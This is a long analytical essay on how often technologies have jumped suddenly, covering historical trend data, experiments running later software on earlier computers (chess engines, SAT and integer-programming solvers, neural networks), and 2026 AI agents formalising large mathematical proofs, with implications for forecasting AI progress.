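Nuclear weapons are the best example of a jump that came from a new physical principle. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Yet the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

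Jumps were much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting uncertain ones, against 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Cotra's point that a measure moves more smoothly when many people are paying to improve it. Grace found no jumps in the three trends closest to overall value for money, but that is a small sample, and these trends are so poorly recorded that jumps would be easy to miss.

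### Poor first versions and quick improvement

Rick Korzekwa, another AI Impacts researcher, notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The Atlantic cases fit this pattern. The first steamship to cross the ocean was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. Similarly, the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Engineers trying to reach a milestone give up almost everything else. The atomic bomb of 1945 is his clearest exception, because its makers had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials.

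New technologies then tend to improve quickly. Korzekwa's figures make it possible to estimate how large the skew has been:

| Field | Time to double, before | Time to double, after | Rough skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic crossing speed, from sail to steam | 300 years | 50 years | 6 |
| Telecommunications, before and after fibre optics | 6 years | 2 years | 3 |
| Brightest artificial light, before and after the laser | 10 years | 6 months | 20 |

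The skew for explosives was much larger. Energy per unit of weight rose by 20 per cent in the century before 1945, and then a thousandfold between the first nuclear weapon and 1960. The first rate doubles the energy every 380 years and the second every year and a half, a difference of about 250 times. That is still far smaller than the 100,000-fold difference Pope calculated for culture and genes.

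A new method that starts out poor and improves quickly will normally speed up progress without causing a sudden jump. A jump can happen if something delays the switch to the new method, as the width of the Atlantic did, or if secrecy and heavy spending let developers skip the poor versions.

Korzekwa also found that famous inventions often followed a period of rapid but less well-known progress. This earlier progress left less room for the famous invention to produce a large improvement. Penicillin, for example, replaced a syphilis treatment that people had already called a "magic bullet". It may have been little more effective than the older drug, though far less unpleasant to take, and Grace found no sudden drop in syphilis deaths.

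Korzekwa offers these patterns as impressions and thinks there is about an even chance that at least one is mostly wrong. He noticed them in technologies that people had suggested as possible examples of sudden jumps, so they may not hold for technology in general.

In Grace's data, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick count, though, and the method may account for part of the connection, because a change of pace in a trend with few data points can look like a discontinuity.

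### A wider survey

Sempere tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' sample. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, from candle making to spaceflight, and judged each mostly by reading its article. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He described the discontinuities in 12 of the technologies (24 per cent) as "big".

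Sempere's twelve technologies in 50 is a smaller share than AI Impacts' 32 per cent, but AI Impacts had chosen trends that people already suspected of jumping. In an ordinary list of technologies, far fewer should meet AI Impacts' standards than met Sempere's. He assumed that a third of his twelve would pass the stricter test, which gives four in 50, or 8 per cent.

The two counts differ partly because AI Impacts required numbers and a clear earlier trend. Sempere wanted to include jumps that nobody had measured, and thought it absurd to leave out the fall in book prices after the printing press. He also judged whole fields, while AI Impacts tested one measure at a time. Aviation has dozens of possible measures, and a break in any of them might qualify as a jump in his count.

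Some of the events Sempere counted matter less for the speed argument. A critic pointed out that petroleum use will shoot up whenever petroleum replaces a worse fuel, even if people heat their homes only slightly better. Others doubted that a new kind of transistor in 1959 had caused a jump, since it was slower and less reliable at first and computing power per dollar kept rising at about the same pace.

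Eight subjects appeared in both investigations. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts confirmed three, all large and clear. A researcher familiar with the AI Impacts project took this to suggest that about 42 per cent of broad, promising fields contain a jump somewhere. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the comparison suggests that Sempere was finding real jumps and using a lenient standard to count them.

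Sempere estimated that a technology has roughly a 10 per cent chance of ever showing a large, clear jump and that, if it does, the chance of the jump coming in any given year is about 1 per cent. The yearly figure comes from an average wait of 88 years, counted from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever came later. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere guessed the share that would pass the stricter test and AI Impacts started from a biased sample. For AI he raised his estimates to 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, but said he had no principled way of doing so.

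### Tools that help to make tools

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists several tools that improved the making of tools but did not cause explosive progress, even though such tools should be especially good at speeding it up. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them. Printed books spread the knowledge people needed to write and print more books. Computers helped engineers design better computer chips. In each case the feedback was "subcritical", meaning that each round of improvement led to a smaller next round.

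If each unit of improvement leads to $k$ further units, and those lead to $k$ times as many again, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}, \qquad 0 \le k < 1.$$

A feedback loop with $k$ below 1 can be very valuable. It doubles the original gain when $k$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when $k$ is 0.9. The total grows without limit only when $k$ reaches 1, as in a nuclear pile.

The steam engine is weak evidence for how small $k$ usually is. British income per person never grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the 1700s. But James Watt's much more efficient engine went on sale only in the 1770s, and steam supplied little of the economy's power for decades after that. National income is also too broad a measure to show whether mining itself sped up. Electricity took time too, as factory owners first used electric motors in place of a central steam engine and gained much more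 later, when they rearranged their factories to suit the motors.

Printing probably made the number of books grow faster. Grace could not find a clear jump in the number, partly because the data had only one point per century, but growth was faster afterwards. The real price of books fell sharply after the press removed one bottleneck, but it had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when cheap paper replaced parchment and removed another.

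Sempere first suggested that Europeans had borrowed printing from China and that it became far more efficient with a small alphabet. A commenter replied that European and Chinese printers had almost certainly had no contact. Gutenberg's main advance, a way to cast large numbers of identical metal letters, had no Chinese precedent. Sempere accepted that his story was probably wrong.

Chip design looks like the best evidence against fast feedback. Engineers once drew circuits largely by hand, and later described them in languages such as Verilog, which software can turn into a detailed design. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, with no break when these tools arrived.

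But perhaps the number of transistors kept doubling only because design tools kept improving, in which case the tools were essential even though they never caused an acceleration. Suppose each doubling takes twice as much design work as the last, and better software makes engineers twice as productive every two years. The number of transistors then doubles every two years, and a chart shows no acceleration. If the software had stopped improving and companies had hired no more engineers, the next doublings would have taken four years, then eight, then sixteen.

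The straight line on the chart is consistent with better tools offsetting the growing difficulty of chip design, but also with the tools hardly mattering. To tell which is right, someone would have to estimate how long engineers would have needed to design later chips with earlier tools. The tools clearly helped a great deal, since modern chips hold billions of transistors, which nobody could place by hand in a reasonable time. Still, the chart shows that the tools' contribution did not grow faster than the difficulty of the work, which is what a forecaster wants to know. For AI progress to speed up, the contribution of better research tools would have to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

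Fast trends also make jumps hard to detect. A tool that suddenly allowed 20 per cent more transistors would put chips only about six months ahead of Moore's law. A ten-year jump would need 32 times as many transistors at once, and a hundred-year jump about a million billion times as many. By AI Impacts' measure, large jumps are therefore much more likely in slow fields than in fast ones.

### Breaks in knowledge without jumps in performance

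Patents offer another way to look for transfer, because each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, define a technological discontinuity by the knowledge behind it and leave performance aside. They look for patents that join previously separate lines of work and strongly influence what comes later. Their best measure gives each patent the score

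$$\frac{m}{1+b+m}\,P,$$

where $m$ is the number of main lines of work that meet in the patent, $b$ is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites, and $P$ measures how much of its knowledge persists in later patents. Dividing by $1+b+m$ stops a patent from scoring highly just because it cites a great many others.

They tested the score on artificial networks of patents in which a single patent joined two unrelated fields. The score placed that patent in the top three 96 to 99 per cent of the time. As they admit, this is unsurprising, since they built the test around the same idea as the score. They then scored more than 33,000 real patents on magnetic storage. Three patents that experts already considered a breakthrough ranked second, fifth and eleventh.

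Those three concerned giant magnetoresistance, an effect that physicists discovered in 1988 and that makes the sensor in a hard disk far more sensitive. Older sensors supported up to 3.3 gigabits per square inch, and the new ones supported more than 10. But storage density had been rising by about 35 per cent a year, so tripling it amounted to less than four years of ordinary progress. Park and Magee do not consider this statistically surprising, though they report that density began to rise more steeply in the mid-1990s. The new sensor probably did not start this faster growth, because the first disk to use it came out in 1997, but it may have helped to sustain it.

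Park and Magee go further and conclude that nobody has shown a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. They argue that apparent jumps in fast-moving fields often come from missing data between two distant points. This doesn't refute AI Impacts' best cases, such as the jump in the speed of transatlantic messages, since no ship could have made the crossing in hours. But it suggests that people can bring new knowledge into a field quite suddenly while the field's main measures keep rising smoothly.

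### What Google DeepMind takes from the record

Google DeepMind uses AI Impacts' findings in its plan for making advanced AI safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of AI and prepare for the next one, without guarding against an arbitrarily capable system from the start.

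The paper points out that large jumps have been rare in other technologies. It attributes this to bottlenecks and to the many separate contributions in a crowded field, which leave any one breakthrough with little effect on the whole.

AI Impacts, however, measured jumps against calendar time, while DeepMind's assumption concerns progress relative to inputs such as money and research effort. The atomic bomb was a jump in time, but part of the cause was a jump in spending, so it would look smaller if measured against money or effort. AI Impacts' record may therefore exaggerate how often results jump without a matching jump in inputs. DeepMind also expects that AI that automates research could cause a large jump in calendar time, and would still count this as continuous because research effort would have jumped too. People would still have little time to react to such a jump, and DeepMind's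 response is that AI will also have to do much of the safety work.

The DeepMind paper considers thresholds the most convincing reason to expect a jump, but gives them little weight because thresholds are common and jumps are rare. The historical cases suggest more caution about discounting them. At least three of AI Impacts' ten largest jumps involved a threshold: the range of aircraft, the range of missiles, and the amount of material needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Most thresholds may not cause jumps, but they seem to play a part in a good share of the jumps that happen.

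DeepMind also describes a danger that closely resembles the transfer of a new technique to existing machines. Someone outside a company might find a cheap new way to get much better work from AI models already in use, and many people would then suddenly have access to AI abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

A jump in AI could also be dangerous without being large by AI Impacts' standard. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one participant imagined a secret trillion-dollar project in a field whose biggest projects cost about $100 million. According to the DeepMind paper, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, having ten thousand times as much computing power would put the project less than seven years ahead, which is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

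## Experiments that run later software on earlier computers

Researchers can sometimes run later programs on old computers that still work, or on modern computers slowed down to imitate old ones. This lets them check whether later gains in software would have been any use in an earlier period. Nobody can run a similar test on a Victorian shipyard by giving it a modern engine to see how far ahead it would have moved.

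### The four-way design

A complete test takes old and new software and runs each on an old and a new computer. Suppose the four combinations solve these numbers of problems per hour (the numbers are invented):

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1 | 20 |
| New software | 10 | 1,000 |

A faster computer alone accounts for a factor of 20. Running the new software on the old computer is the test of transfer, because it shows that people in the earlier period could have solved ten problems an hour with later ideas.

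The new software is ten times better than the old on the old computer and fifty times better on the new one. The extra factor of five comes from techniques that help only on a big machine. An improvement in method whose benefit grows with the computing power used is called a *scale-dependent gain*. Anyone who tested the software only on new computers would overestimate what it could have done on earlier ones.

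In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean result from a test of this kind. He wanted to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The tester first runs the old program on its usual computer and measures how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. The new program then runs on its usual computer, and the tester measures how much power the old program needs to catch up. If the new program can win with 1 per cent of the old computer's power, software has improved a hundredfold for that computer. If the old program also needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to catch up, the remaining factor of a hundred is adaptation.

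### A modern chess program with a 1994 computer's power

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a writer using the name hippke, had already done part of this. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine in a game. The program then played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. From old benchmarks, hippke estimated the year when an ordinary computer could first have examined that many positions in the time a tournament allows.

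In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. Stockfish 8, a later chess program, rates about 3,000 when limited to the power of a good home computer from 1997. It drops to Kasparov's level with the power of a 100 MHz desktop computer that went on sale in 1994. So with the right program, an ordinary desktop could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

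The largest overhang was slightly more than ten years, or between a hundred and a thousand times the computing power. If someone had released Stockfish 8 in the mid-1990s, chess programs would have made a jump just large enough to meet AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. However, the dates could be wrong by up to two years, and hippke gave the program the same amount of memory throughout, which is unrealistic for the oldest machines.

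The overhang was smaller on the computers of the 1980s, because a very slow machine can't do much with any method. Programs that judge positions with a neural network lose more strength than Stockfish 8 when they have less computing. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a mid-1990s processor, but Stockfish 8 needs only half as much computing for the same rating. An older machine may not be able to run Leela at all, depending on the size of the network. Neural-network programs can beat conventional ones on modern hardware, but they would have been the worse choice for the old machines.

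### An old chess program on a modern computer

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran the reverse test, matching Stockfish on a modern computer against Rebel 6, from a family of programs that were among the strongest in the world between 1980 and 2005. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Without a single draw, Rebel 6 couldn't be given a rating, so the match showed only that the gap was very large.

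A comparison over eight years worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same period, a good home processor became about eight times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software accounts for about 60 per cent of the progress. Measured in rating points, hippke puts software's share at 50 to 70 per cent. All the games allowed 30 seconds or less of thinking time, so the result may not hold for longer games.

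These two tests leave Christiano's question partly open. The test with the 1994 computer covers most of a 25-year period, while the successful reverse test covers only eight years and uses different programs, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much was adaptation.

Each doubling of computing power adds about 300 rating points at very low power, but only about 30 after ten further doublings. A fixed lead in rating points is therefore equivalent to a much larger increase in computing power on a fast machine than on a slow one. Suppose a new program is 300 points better than an old one at every level of computing power. The old program could catch up with one doubling on the slow machine, but would need ten or more on the fast machine, which is over a thousand times the computing power.

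Stored knowledge seems to add only modestly to the strength of modern chess programs. By hippke's estimate, the largest tables of solved endgames, which take up 140 terabytes, add only about 50 points, and opening books add little. But programmers have also used fast computers to tune their programs' rules of thumb over very large numbers of games, and hippke did not measure what that tuning adds.

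In the board game Go, a program's strength depends almost entirely on stored knowledge. One commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that KataGo, a program built around a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it hardly looks ahead. Older Go programs can't reach that level on a large cluster of computers. A 20-year-old computer might well run a small network like this, but nobody could have trained the network on such a computer.

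### Logic solvers on a 1999 computer

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a long logical formula and tries to make it true by setting each variable to true or false. Engineers use these solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers (from 1996 to 2003) and new ones (from 2016 to 2019) on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems at least one solver in each group of three solved.

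| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

By this count, twenty years of better software helped exactly as much as twenty years of better hardware. On average, software helped slightly more. The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, while the old solvers solved 80 on the new one.

The new solvers solved 37 more problems than the old ones on the 1999 computer and 74 more on the 2019 one, so some of the software progress depended on having a faster machine. The second figure might have been higher with harder problems, because the new solvers had solved almost all of the ones in the test.

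MapleSat19 won the main solver competition in 2019 and solved 195 problems on the modern computer, the most of any solver. On the 1999 computer it solved only 77, fewer than the other two new solvers and four more than Grasp, a program from 1996. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of faster computers, solving 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one.

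The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers from several eras in a uniform style, without tricks for particular machines, which makes it easier to compare their underlying ideas. One uses a search method from around 1960. Another uses clause learning, in which the program works out why an attempt failed and avoids repeating the mistake. On the 1999 computer, the older method solved 6 problems and the newer one 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 4 and 98. When a separate program simplified the problems first, the older method's result on the 2019 computer rose to 45 and the newer one's to 104. In both versions of the test, clause learning had a larger lead on the faster computer.

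The choice of problems affects all of these numbers. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early collection because a modern solver solved nearly every problem in it in under a second, and rejected recent competition problems partly because many were too big for the old computer. They also had to install a 2019 operating system on the 1999 machine. The source code of one old solver seems to be lost, and another wouldn't run on any recent system.

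### Linear and integer programming

Airlines, refineries and factories use linear programming to find the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits. Integer programming is a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with the best from around 2020. On the same modern computer, the newer solvers were about nine times faster at linear problems and fifty times faster at integer ones.

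To measure hardware progress separately, Koch and colleagues ran the same solver code on 16 problems. A typical problem took about 19 minutes on a Pentium III and under one minute on a modern desktop, so hardware had become about twenty times faster. At that pace, the software gains equaled about 15 years of hardware progress for linear problems and 26 years for integer ones.

However, the new solvers will not run on the old 32-bit machines, so the experiment could not test whether their gains transfer to earlier hardware. The factors of nine and fifty apply to a modern computer, where the new solvers could use eight processor cores and far more memory. People in 2001 might have gained less from the new solvers.

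On integer problems, earlier computers might have gained nearly as much from the new methods as later ones. A solver normally searches a large tree of possibilities. Most of the new methods reduce the number of branches it has to search, whereas extra processor cores mainly let it search more branches at once. Koch and colleagues think this is why software and hardware are now diverging somewhat. Methods that avoid searching should be just as useful on a slow computer with one core, provided they fit in its memory.

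The average speed-up also leaves out the biggest change. Of 240 recent integer problems, the old solvers failed to solve 149 within a day, even on the modern computer, while the new ones typically needed under two minutes. Koch and colleagues did not turn this into a single speed-up, because the figure would depend on arbitrary choices. Counting each failure as a finish at the time limit would have given a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Heavy penalties for failure could have given 8,125.

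Faster hardware could not have replaced these methods. The old solvers usually finished a problem fairly soon or not at all, and only 14 problems took them more than two hours but less than a day. A computer twelve times faster would therefore have brought very few extra problems within a two-hour limit.

Gains were similar in earlier decades. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that better methods made CPLEX, a widely used linear solver, about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. Bixby helped develop CPLEX, so he is not a disinterested source.

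Katja Grace made a broader comparison in 2013, covering chess, Go, physics simulation, integer programming and SAT solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises her as finding that gains from better methods were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, and usually came in small steps. Grace thought this progress was probably better than typical, since people notice and measure fast-improving fields. A critic of Christiano's proposal suspected the opposite bias in chess, because a field with a long, steady record is one where no single breakthrough changed everything. For some other problems, a single paper has cut the computing needed by many orders of magnitude.

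### A 1989 neural network with later methods

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and took three days to train on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it on a laptop, where training took about 90 seconds, and then added methods from the following 33 years one at a time. Before these additions, his copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original paper.

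| Change (each added to the ones before) | Errors on 2,007 images |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| A later way of scoring mistakes in training | 87 |
| A later procedure for adjusting the network | 72 |
| Training images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Parts of the network switched off at random in training, and simpler artificial neurons | 32 |

The later methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors without making the network any slower to use. But they needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost twelve days in 1989. A shortage of training images also limited the 1989 network. With about seven times as many images, the errors fell from 82 to 54 without the later methods and to 24 with them.

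After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a small version of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it did worse than the old kind of network. Several other important inventions since 1989 help mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had travelled back to that year, he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy substituted images from a similar collection. He also seems to have judged his changes on the same test images he used for the final count, which makes the improvement look slightly larger than it would on new images. The experiment is still good evidence that some later methods would have worked on a 1989 computer and that some of the most important ones would not.

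Image recognition in the 2010s shows a larger gain. By 2019, according to Hernandez and Brown, developers could match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, with a forty-fourth of the computing originally used to train it. Because the comparison uses a level of performance already reached in 2012, it is close to how much less computing researchers at the time would have needed with the later methods.

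### Gains that appear only at large scale

For language models, the gains seem far larger. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On the face of it, a developer using 2023 methods could have matched a 2012-style model with 1/22,000 of the computing. If that were also true of small computers, the machines of 2012 had an enormous overhang.

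In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the inventions made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, but their effects partly overlap. When the researchers included other people's estimates for inventions they had not tested, including better training text, the total came to about 76, which is nearly 300 times too small to account for those gains.

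They found most of the missing gain by varying the amount of computing. Before 2017, many language models used a design called an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. As training computing $C$ increases, each design's error falls towards a minimum that no model can beat. Suppose the part of the error above that minimum is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the older design and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the newer one. The newer design can then match the older one with $f(C)$ times less computing, where

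$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with scale. For example, when $\alpha$ is two thirds of $\beta$, a thousand times more computing makes the gain ten times larger.

In the experiments, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM when both had to reach an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one. Later changes to the transformer's design barely affected how its advantage grew. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the computing that leading developers used in 2023:

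| Source of improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic measure. For a model trained with about a millionth as much computing, the whole gain since 2012 might be only twentyfold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that hardware improved more than that, by about 32 times in ten years if it followed Moore's law. So someone who took the methods of 2023 back to a small computer might have gained the equivalent of eight or nine years of hardware progress, which is useful but far less than a factor of thousands.

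Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to say how fast methods are improving. If developers keep using the same modern design and train it with more computing power every year, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Their efficiency doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A chart of "algorithmic progress" that uses the LSTM as its baseline could therefore keep rising for years without any new inventions.

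The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, while an earlier version of the paper extended the results to $10^{23}$. That version estimated a gain of over 20,000, compared with 3,360 in the current one, though part of the difference comes from the larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how they fit the LSTM's curve, and that better settings might improve the LSTM. The experiments show that the gain grows with scale over the range they tested, but its size at the scale of the biggest models is much less certain.

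### Better training text

Part of what people call algorithmic progress may not come from better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters use the term for any progress that computing power doesn't explain, and that most of that progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but now they filter, rewrite and generate much of the text.

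Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with a larger version of the four-way design. They took one published model-building method and one published collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At the largest scale they tried, six years of better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model-building reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain from using the latest of both was less than the product of the two, at 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over the six years.

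This fits reasonably well with Gundlach and colleagues' results. By 2019 the starting point was already a transformer, and both teams found only small gains from later changes to its design. Patel and Han also think that experiments on small models may overestimate the value of good text, because small models have little capacity and easily waste it on rubbish. Many changes to the models let developers use more computing, rather than save it, by stopping very large training runs from breaking down. In Christiano's terms, this is adaptation to bigger computers, and it would have been almost useless on a small one.

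Epoch AI thinks both scale and data matter, but is not sure that they explain the whole gain. In the year before the analysis, AI improved without much growth in training compute, which favours better data as the explanation for that year. Epoch's estimate of the overall pace is therefore rough, at a tenfold gain in efficiency every year, with a range of 2 to 50.

A recent result suggests larger gains at small scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which is very low by today's standards, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. The comparison with Patel and Han's factor of 15 is not exact, because they counted arithmetic operations, while training time also falls when a program makes better use of the same chips. Still, if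 most of the 700-fold gain would have been possible on 2019 machines, those machines had a much larger overhang than the other small-scale experiments suggest.

### Running a method and discovering it

All of these tests start with a finished method developed by people who had later computers, so a program that runs well on an old machine is not necessarily one that the machine's owners could have found.

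Karpathy could see the effect of a change within minutes. Fifty experiments at 90 seconds each would take 75 minutes. In 1989 the same experiments would have taken 150 days, and longer for changes that require extra training. The old workstation could have run his final network, but finding that network would have taken much of a year.

Old computers can also make it hard to tell which ideas are good. On the 1999 machine, MapleSat19 looked barely better than a program from 1996, so a developer working then could reasonably have given up on it. The same thing has happened with language models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. They got the balance wrong, partly because they worked it out on small models, where the mistake made little difference. Another team corrected it in 2022 with larger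 experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of computing makes scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

Bixby describes a similar case from the 1960s, in which an early integer-programming code ran on a computer that could store its work only on tape. Winding the tape back and forth was so slow that the program had to follow each branch of the search to the bottom before it tried another. Better machines arrived around 1970 and solved problems faster, but Bixby thinks it mattered more that programmers could try methods that had been unworkable, such as choosing the most promising branch first.

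A method may also depend on the results of earlier large computations. In a technique called distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT and took only 3 per cent as much computing to train. But a developer with only enough computing to train DistilBERT could not have trained BERT first, and so would have had no larger model for it to imitate.

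Good ideas sometimes go unused for reasons other than slow hardware. The dual simplex method for linear programming dates from 1954, but solvers began to use it as a general method only around 1990. During that time, many people believed that linear programming had reached its final form. A theoretical breakthrough in 1984 revived their interest, and within a few years they had greatly improved both old and new methods. Faster computers helped, but much of the delay was probably because few people were trying to improve the methods.

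A jump can happen on existing computers only if someone finds the better method while those computers are still in use. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke expects future programs to get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware. That is a guess based on chess, but gains of that size are consistent with the results for other problems. Many of today's machines could quickly become far more useful if researchers can find such methods with small experiments. But if the search requires much faster computers, most of today's machines will have been scrapped by the time it succeeds.

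## What happens when new AI tools are turned on old backlogs

People can return to unfinished work when better tools arrive. In early 2026, mathematicians still relied on thousands of pages of proof that no computer had checked, and programmers relied on code that nobody had proved safe. AI developers have since applied their systems to both backlogs.

### Checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

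Mathematicians usually leave out steps that other experts will find obvious, but a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, needs every step. Rewriting a proof in this complete form is called *formalising* it, and it is extremely slow work for people.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993 and published a corrected version in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began to formalise a modern version of the proof with a five-year grant of £1 million. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he describes spending most of 2025 with several collaborators on a single result known since the 1960s.

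In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic set dozens of agents running its Claude model to work on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. They finished in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from people about what to do next. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs. According to the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents' plan on the fifth morning allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, and they completed it that evening.

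The size of this jump depends on how one measures it. Eleven days is less than a hundredth of five years. But Buzzard's grant runs until about 2029, so the agents finished only about three years before his project was due to end. The true lead is longer, because he did not plan to formalise all the older results the proof uses, but it may still be less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

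Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which. Agents could use it to see what to prove next and to find results others had already proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* argues that the platform made the difference, because the model had not changed. If so, Claude already had most of the ability it needed, and Prove2Me made that ability usable on a project of this size.

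The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover a proof. They also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. The number of checked theorems jumped, but mathematicians learned little new about numbers. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that Wiles was right, and wrote that the formal version "adds nothing" to the mathematics.

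Other mathematicians can't easily build on the new code through Mathlib, either. The library's reviewers are reluctant to read more, since most of the AI-written code they receive is poor, and they already have about 3,000 proposed changes open. Writing formal proofs has become much faster, but people still have to spend time reviewing them for the shared library.

### The classification of finite simple groups

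A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages, though Scientific American notes that some people estimate closer to 10,000.

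*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to formalise the theorem's whole proof in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. A member of the Lean community (2024) had called the job hopeless for people because of its length, but a good challenge for AI.

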